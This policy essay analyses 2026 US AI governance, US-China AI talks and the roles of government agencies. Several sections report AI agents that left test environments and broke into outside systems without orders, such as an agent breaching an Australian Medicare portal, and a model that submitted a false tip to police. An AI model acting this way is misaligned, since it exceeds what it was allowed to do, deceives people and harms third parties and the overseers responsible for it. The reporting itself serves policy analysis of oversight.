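Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House then drafted an executive order, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May in front of AI executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

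David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar," who still advised him, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump gave reporters a similar reason. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the order too, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays another explanation, that the top chief executives couldn't attend the photo opportunity.

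The draft imposed no obligations on AI companies. They could choose to give the government access to a powerful model up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and a separate clause ruled out any licensing requirement. Trump had called the order a "blocker", but Tech Policy Press pointed out that the text did not fully support this description. Still, Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast race, because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They thought the order was worth the delay because, without it, the government would still get early access, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

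Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days later without a ceremony. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had revived it with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with winning a shorter window and voluntary terms. But the leaked draft was already voluntary, so he must have won that point before 21 May. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the leaked draft and the signed order "nearly identical". The main change was cutting the window from 90 days to 30.

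Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA leads classified tests of how well a model can attack computers. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as banks or utilities, which the government helps choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days, although several news reports described the period as 30 days before public release.

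The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to join. It is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In early August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the White House reviewed the finished framework for early access with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but did not publish the testing rules.

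The order's language fits the asset frame. Trump promised to enhance "our global AI dominance", and the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contrasted his partnership with industry and Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The measures fit the weapon frame better, because officials test how well a model attacks and help decide who gets it first. The scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but ignored its operators. The White House intended this limit and announced, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

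*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing that Biden arranged with companies in 2023, "reoriented around cybersecurity". A company faces no penalty for staying out, though Levi and colleagues think it may find government contracts harder to win. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary terms but worried that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

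The NSA's role also raises the problem of EternalBlue again, because the order offers the agency up to 30 days of exclusive access to models that can find thousands of flaws. The order leaves open whether the NSA must report the flaws it finds to the clearinghouse. A company could ask for limits on how the NSA uses its model, but would have trouble checking whether the agency kept to them.

### AI agents that broke in without orders

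Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents that summer, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

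These incidents belong in the hazard frame because no rival, thief or terrorist was involved, they could have happened in any country's laboratories, and an American monopoly on AI would not have prevented them. The June order was poorly suited to them, though Trump signed it before most of the disclosures. Its 30-day period begins when a company is nearly ready to share a model, but many of these agents got out while the company was still testing them. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI to break into computer systems, and the main computer-crime law requires that they do so knowingly or intentionally.

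### The accord of 29 September

Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It describes four layers of control that a company should have:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use, and that keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
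2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on their findings.

The accord has no supervisor and no penalties. Banks have organized their risk controls in a similar way for years, but a bank that neglects them can expect its supervisor to fine it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but has no common measure of whether they are strict enough. Khlaaf and West had made the same complaint about AI safety in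 general.

The accord's wording is closer to the hazard frame than the June order's, because it covers misaligned models and unintended break-ins, which are dangerous whoever owns the technology. But the government left every decision with the companies and slowed none of them down, as one would expect if its main fear was still losing the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," though according to the accord's text, its measures may one day become law. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks credited Trump, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

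### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, White House, 2026). He later called anyone who kept using the old term "the enemy".

The order did not change what the law covers. Trump defined "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Laws keep the old term unless Congress changes them. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose wording for a new legal definition.

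Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) cites a State Department page that calls a program its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. New bodies also use the name, including a Super Intelligence force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

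The new name fits the asset frame because Trump chose it to convey promise and "limitless opportunities". It also makes it harder for people worried about loss of control to refer specifically to AI that surpasses the best human minds, which is the only kind that some of their gravest warnings concern. Senator Bernie Sanders means such systems when he calls for a ban on superintelligence, but the government's use of the word would also cover spam filters. Trump himself hinted at the older meaning in December. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

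### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked Congress to require frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block training that it judged too risky, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

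Amodei's proposed waiting period is very different from the one in the June order. Trump's 30 days concern the release of a model to other people, while Amodei's compulsory wait would apply even to a model kept inside the company, because he is worried about AI systems improving their successors faster than anyone can check them. This time the measure matches the hazard argument behind it. The upper end of his range is 90 days, the same length that Trump refused in May.

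Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can often do this by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Anthropic already has evaluators and lawyers, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that slowed all frontier AI development would help protect its position. The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk doesn't refute the charge, since they run large AI companies too.

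On the other hand, the wait would apply first to the company with the strongest model, often Anthropic, and small companies don't train such models. Whether the plan would protect incumbents depends on details such as who sets the threshold, who appoints the evaluators, and whether a challenger with a weaker model is exempt. Congress could write those details to suit newcomers. It would have a harder time addressing Sacks's earlier objection that delay would help China, because an American law cannot make a Chinese laboratory wait.

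### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027, sooner than intended.

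Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

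A weakness in an algorithm is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. Thousands of products may use the same mathematics, so no single company can issue a patch, and replacing the algorithm takes years. That is a good reason to withhold the method of attack, but it also means that for some time a few people in two companies, and perhaps some in the US government, may know how to attack systems that much of the world still relies on.

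The companies warned everyone to move to safer standards, treating the weaknesses as a hazard that all countries share. But they told the US government about the weaknesses first and withheld the method from everyone else, as one would with a weapon. A foreign ministry that uses the affected algorithms has to trust the NSA not to exploit the weaknesses before the ministry has switched, and the NSA's history gives it little reason for that trust.

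### Did concern about AI as a hazard gain ground?

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the June order and in a national security memorandum issued four days later. Klare is right that policy became more cautious. In January Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and in September the president signed a document that asked companies to monitor alignment. But caution about hackers is different from caution about AI systems that nobody controls.

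| | Frame in the wording | Frame implied by the measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Asset | Weapon | Federal agencies |
| September accord | Hazard | Asset | Nobody |
| Renaming order | Asset | None, since only the wording changes | Federal agencies |
| Amodei's proposal | Hazard | Hazard | Frontier companies, if Congress passed it |
| Cryptography announcement | Hazard | Weapon and hazard | Nobody |

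Official policy adopted the language of the hazard frame, but its deadlines, classified tests and clearinghouse were for cybersecurity. Before the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, an NSA test of the model's hacking skill would not have shown whether the model would attack the portal unasked. The clearinghouse might have helped if the portal ran software whose flaws American companies had already found and patched. The accord's first layer directly addresses the problem of a model attacking unasked, but it is only a promise.

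The companies changed more than the government did. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without any live internet connection (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Both companies restricted their own research without a government order, though the publicity and the prospect of regulation must have made the decision easier.

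Some people who worry about loss of control have adopted the language of security. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, responded to the June order by asking for power to block systems that pose "an unacceptable national security risk", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). This may be a good tactic, because keeping an agent inside its test environment is partly a cybersecurity problem. Levi and colleagues also think the voluntary framework could become the foundation for stronger federal oversight, as Sacks feared.

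The tests would have to change, however, because they select models by their skill at hacking. A scheme designed to catch the next model like Mythos would probably not have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. In July, when Haiku was most of a year old, it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not learn where the tip had come from for two months.

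## US–China talks and the case for AI as a danger to every state

While American officials argued over how to test American models, they were talking to China. The two governments began official talks on AI in 2024, on the premise that some of its dangers threaten both countries, whoever is ahead. By December 2026 they had produced a joint statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on what either country may build.

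### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the first AI talks in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

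The American delegates treated AI as a hazard, while the Chinese delegates treated it as an asset that the United States was keeping from them. The Chinese complaint had some logic, because a government that restricts a rival's chips and then proposes safety talks gives the rival a reason to suspect its motives.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement fits the view of AI as a hazard to every state, because a machine that launched missiles by mistake would be a disaster whichever country owned it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each country already had its own reasons for the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

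The Lima statement also covers less than it seems to, because an AI system could still warn of a missile attack and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. This requirement protects people only if the decision-maker has the time and confidence to doubt the system. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

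The Trump administration never scheduled a second round after taking office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### Three summits in 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander credit Claude Mythos with reviving the talks. Trump visited Beijing five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side on AI, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

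Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, worked out the details during trade consultations on 20 September. Four days later, during Xi's visit to the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control" in his opening remarks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

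The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term "AI".

Both governments promised another exchange by November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented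 summit*, 2026).

It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session itself. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still listed the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have published results. The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If he is right, the understanding extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But in Xinhua's account, Xi spoke only of human control in general, and nobody has defined a "major" action. An officer who approves a target after twenty seconds would probably satisfy the rule. On 21 November in Geneva, the United States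 and Russia kept any commitment to a binding treaty out of the new mandate on autonomous weapons.

### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the most concrete product of the talks, but its terms remain vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

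Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into an American power company. Investigators trace the intrusion to China, and officials in Washington have to decide whether it is an attack. Beijing might prevent retaliation by promptly explaining the accident and how to stop the agent.

The company would first have to notice the escape and report it. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only months later. Beijing would then have to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Finally, Washington would have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the intrusion could also blame a runaway agent. Regular reports of small incidents would help, because officials on both sides would learn what an honest report looks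 like before they had to rely on one.

### Which frames the officials used

| Statement | Frame |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024: humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Hazard |
| Bessent, May 2026: keep the models from non-state actors | Weapon |
| Bessent, May 2026: the United States can talk because it leads | Asset |
| Bessent, September 2026: runaway agents are a shared risk | Hazard |
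| Trump, September 2026: leave AI where it is | Asset |
| Xi, September and November 2026: keep AI under human control | Hazard |

Bessent's remark about non-state actors fits the weapon frame because it concerns who holds the technology. According to the Fudan analysis, the remark moved the conversation away from the two countries' military rivalry and toward a threat both could acknowledge.

The talks have so far avoided the problem of open-weight models. Nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight, so any criminal group can download them, and Washington encourages American companies to publish open models too. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press China on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry. They may be right about the diplomacy, but a protocol that ignores open models can't keep capable AI from non-state actors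 for long.

In Beijing Bessent also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why China was interested in guardrails. He was treating it as a bargaining advantage. If AI is a hazard to every state, the reason to talk is almost the opposite, since the country with the most capable models is the most likely place for the first serious accident. The lead is also a fragile basis for diplomacy because it is small. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, according to Stanford figures cited in the Fudan analysis.

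By September Bessent had added runaway agents to his list of shared risks, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Asked about an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, he blamed OpenAI's management and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. His diagnosis fits the hazard frame, but he left the remedy to the companies, as the White House accord did nine days later.

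Xi named no enemy, and his words fit the hazard frame better than anything Trump said. But "human control" can mean several things. Chinese officials associate AI safety with stability, and since 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". By that standard, a model that criticizes the Communist Party is out of human control, even if it is doing exactly what its user asked. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that humans must control AI but disagree about what counts as a loss of control.

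### How China combines the frames

China's leaders mostly describe AI as a source of growth. In August 2025 the government launched "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life that targets more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. In this account, even the dialogue with Washington has an economic purpose. A Chinese official called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

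The hazard frame appears in documents about security and emergencies. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public security that also covered food, drugs and biological risks. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to its national emergency response plan. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response. Chinese researchers have begun to test for the same dangers that American researchers test for. According to Singer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks similar to his company's.

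None of this has slowed Chinese AI development. A government can write an emergency plan for AI accidents while encouraging every ministry to use the technology, and the Chinese armed forces are buying AI for "intelligentized" warfare. China's leaders still may not have the same goal as Silicon Valley. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American policy could provoke it into trying.

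Chinese diplomats combine warnings about AI with demands for access to it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", meaning mainly American export controls. In July 2025, three days after Trump released his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China offers developing countries open models and a say in the rules, which serves its commercial and diplomatic interests. Its safety concerns may still be valid despite those interests, as may those of American companies that profit from AI.

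### Manchester and the United Nations

Other governments have reason to treat AI as a common danger, because most will never own a frontier model but would still suffer from an accident. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain, which will preside over the G20 in 2027, will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

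The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a G20 compact would reach the countries that matter most, but the group decides by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would have more influence if it first held its own companies to the rules it wants other countries to adopt.

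In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all governments a place to discuss it. Neither covers military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China prefers to work through the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries, while the Trump administration has preferred direct talks with Beijing. The panel could still be useful to both, since it is easier for rivals to discuss a danger using an assessment that neither of them wrote.

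### Would an AI disaster cross borders?

The argument for joint action has three premises: that some AI disasters would cross borders, that no state can prevent them alone, and that governments can check whether others keep to joint limits.

Small AI accidents have already crossed borders. The agent in the Medicare breach belonged to an American company, and its victims were Australian. Larger accidents could cross borders too, because countries share software and air travel. WannaCry spread around the world even though it could not adapt, and a pathogen designed with AI would spread as natural ones do. AI could also draw countries into war. Rendall and colleagues argue that it makes the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

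A permanent loss of human control would endanger everyone by definition, but nobody has observed anything close to it, and the analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely it is. Many serious AI failures would harm only the country where they happened. If a Chinese province's welfare system wrongly cut off a million pensioners, for example, Americans would be in no danger. The premise that AI endangers every state is well supported for cyberattacks, plausible for biological weapons and uncertain for loss of control, where the possible harm is greatest.

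### Could one country prevent it alone?

A government can do a great deal by itself, such as requiring its laboratories to contain their AI agents, patching its networks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. American precautions matter most now because American companies have the most capable models. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, and American law cannot make a laboratory in Hangzhou contain its agents.

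Some supporters of the asset frame instead propose winning the race and then stopping everyone else from building dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that a frightened rival could start a war before the race was over. The winner would also have to control its own system after a race that rewarded cutting corners on safety.

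Even so, two governments that must both act to prevent a disaster do not always need to make a deal. MacCarthy and Schonander favor what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side explains how it tests and contains its models and then does what it thinks best. This can work for precautions that are worth taking alone. A laboratory that keeps its agents from escaping, for example, benefits whether or not its rival does the same. Parallel action is much less likely to work for a slowdown. A country that waits 90 days before using a new model in research falls behind if its rival doesn't wait, so each would want proof that the other was waiting too.

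### Could anyone check a joint limit?

That proof is the weakest part of the argument. Inspectors can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of what models can do are imprecise. Two governments could sign a treaty banning models above a certain level of hacking skill and then disagree about whether test results show that a model exceeds it.

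A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check. The data centers that host these runs show up in satellite images and use as much electricity as a city. But from outside, an inspector can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Telling the difference would take reliable records from the chips or access to the building, and nothing the two governments have announced would allow either. Developers can also get around such limits by using better training methods or training on a rival model's answers.

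Verification might improve if governments funded it. American and Soviet negotiators took decades to agree on missile inspections. For now, the hazard argument is a good case for incident reports, shared testing methods and secure laboratories, which are useful even if the other side cheats a little. It is a weaker case for a joint slowdown, the measure that people most worried about loss of control want.

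### Chips and the American lead

Critics in Washington suspect that China wants the talks so it can press for looser export controls, as its delegates did in Geneva. Chinese writers have given them grounds for this suspicion. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. An editorial in China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accuses the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The September talks also took place alongside trade negotiations, where officials routinely trade concessions.

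Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the dialogue. Events in 2026 suggest that Washington can keep the two separate. BIS's new restrictions on remote access to American chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip dispute as fresh friction behind a display of warmth. Washington did approve H200 sales to China, but Trump announced this five months before the two governments agreed to restart the talks.

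Another objection is that safety talks will slow the leading country, but that depends on the kind of limit. The American lead would survive if both countries paused for three months, but if they agreed never to exceed a certain level of AI capability, China could catch up to that level and erase the lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue so far contains no commitment to slow AI development. Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that the United States will use safety to keep China behind, which a permanent pause would do but a ceiling would not. Negotiators who wanted a limit would have to address both fears, which is one reason they have started by exchanging information instead.

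Talks could also help a rival by giving away secrets. Singer proposes discussing how to organize tests without revealing testers' specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that get dangerous information out of a model. That is hard in cybersecurity, where a good test of a model's hacking skill may include real security flaws. American officials have also become more protective of the models. On 12 June the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and in July MacCarthy and Schonander reported that it had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

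Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests in his Caixin commentary that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce these requirements on its own companies without inspecting the other's. China already requires security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public, though officials use them largely to control political content. The United States has only voluntary testing, so its government might find it harder to negotiate requirements at home than with China.

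## Which agencies make AI policy and how each sees AI

No single American agency is in charge of AI. In 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for deciding which models needed government tests, while the Commerce Department managed reviews of those models and the Treasury negotiated with China. In October President Trump asked the director of national intelligence to coordinate this work. Officials in these agencies often disagree about AI, and their different jobs may be one reason.

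### Where officials stand and where they sit

The political scientist Graham Allison made this explanation famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that government policy is often a bargain among officials who see different sides of a problem because they have different responsibilities. After American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the military chiefs wanted to bomb the island. The ambassador to the United Nations suggested giving up American missiles in Turkey if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba.

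The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" comes from Rufus Miles, a US budget official. In the late 1940s, one of his examiners, who had often criticized an agency's spending, took a better-paid job there. Miles correctly predicted that the man would soon be defending the agency.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that blaming the bureaucracy excuses the president, who appoints agency heads, chooses whom to listen to and can overrule them all. Officials also don't reliably take the positions their jobs suggest. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in 1962, doubted that the Soviet missiles in Cuba changed the military balance and argued early for a blockade. In 1994 Edward Rhodes tested whether admirals who led the US Navy favored the branch they had come from, such as aviation or submarines, and found little sign of it in their budgets.

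The theory is also hard to refute, because most agencies have several missions and one of them will usually fit whatever an official says. In a later edition, Allison and his co-author, Philip Zelikow, claimed only that officials' jobs strongly influence their views.

### The American agencies

| Agency | Legal power | Work on AI | Usual frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Buys and uses weapons, can bar suppliers from defense work | Spreads AI through the armed forces | Asset |
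| NSA, part of the Department of War | Intercepts foreign communications, protects classified networks | Tests how well models can hack | Weapon |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in Commerce | Licenses exports of dual-use goods | Controls sales of chips | Weapon in its legal reasons, asset in many of its decisions |
| CAISI, in Commerce | None over companies | Tests models by agreement | Weapon and asset |
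| Energy | Runs the nuclear weapons laboratories | Tests for nuclear risks, builds AI for science | Asset and weapon |
| State | Negotiates agreements, licenses exports of arms | Leads diplomacy on military AI | Weapon and asset |
| Treasury | Imposes sanctions, leads the screening of foreign investment | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, talks to China | Mixed |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Can order civilian agencies to patch software, mostly advises companies | Helps utilities and hospitals defend themselves | Weapon and hazard |
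| White House offices | Act through the president's authority | Coordinate the rest | Asset |

None of these agencies has a clear power to stop an American company from training a model or releasing it in the United States. Export law comes closest, because the government can use it to restrict foreigners' access, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June. An agency that wants to see a model before release therefore has to ask the company.

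The Energy Department has unusual power over information because the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon design details secret from the moment anyone writes them down, even if that person never saw a classified document. The department also builds AI. Trump's 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), directed the energy secretary to run a computing platform for science in keeping with its "national security and competitiveness mission". The same laboratory can therefore test whether a model would help someone build a bomb while also using a model to design better nuclear weapons.

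### Britain, China and the European Union

Control of British AI policy has moved toward the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He put the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and on 30 November he announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. The Ministry of Defence still buys military AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the electronic spying agency GCHQ, advises on network defense. The committee can settle disputes between these bodies faster than letters between ministries can, but it also makes policy depend heavily on the prime minister's view of AI.

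In China, the Communist Party's leaders have authority over all the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration checks public chatbots, largely for political content, while the industry ministry and state planners promote adoption. The armed forces answer to the party's Central Military Commission, not to the government. Diplomats offer other countries cooperation on safety, though the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that in Premier Li Qiang's plan for a world AI organization "the institutional architecture is the point". Outsiders rarely see Chinese agencies bargain, so it is hard to know whether these differences reflect disputes or a division of labor.

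The European Union has written the view of AI as a hazard into law more fully than any of the others. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice for these companies lists loss of control among them. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and has been able to seek fines since August 2026.

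The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever supplies it, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act doesn't cover software that guides a French army drone, but it would cover the same software if a mountain rescue service used it to look for lost hikers.
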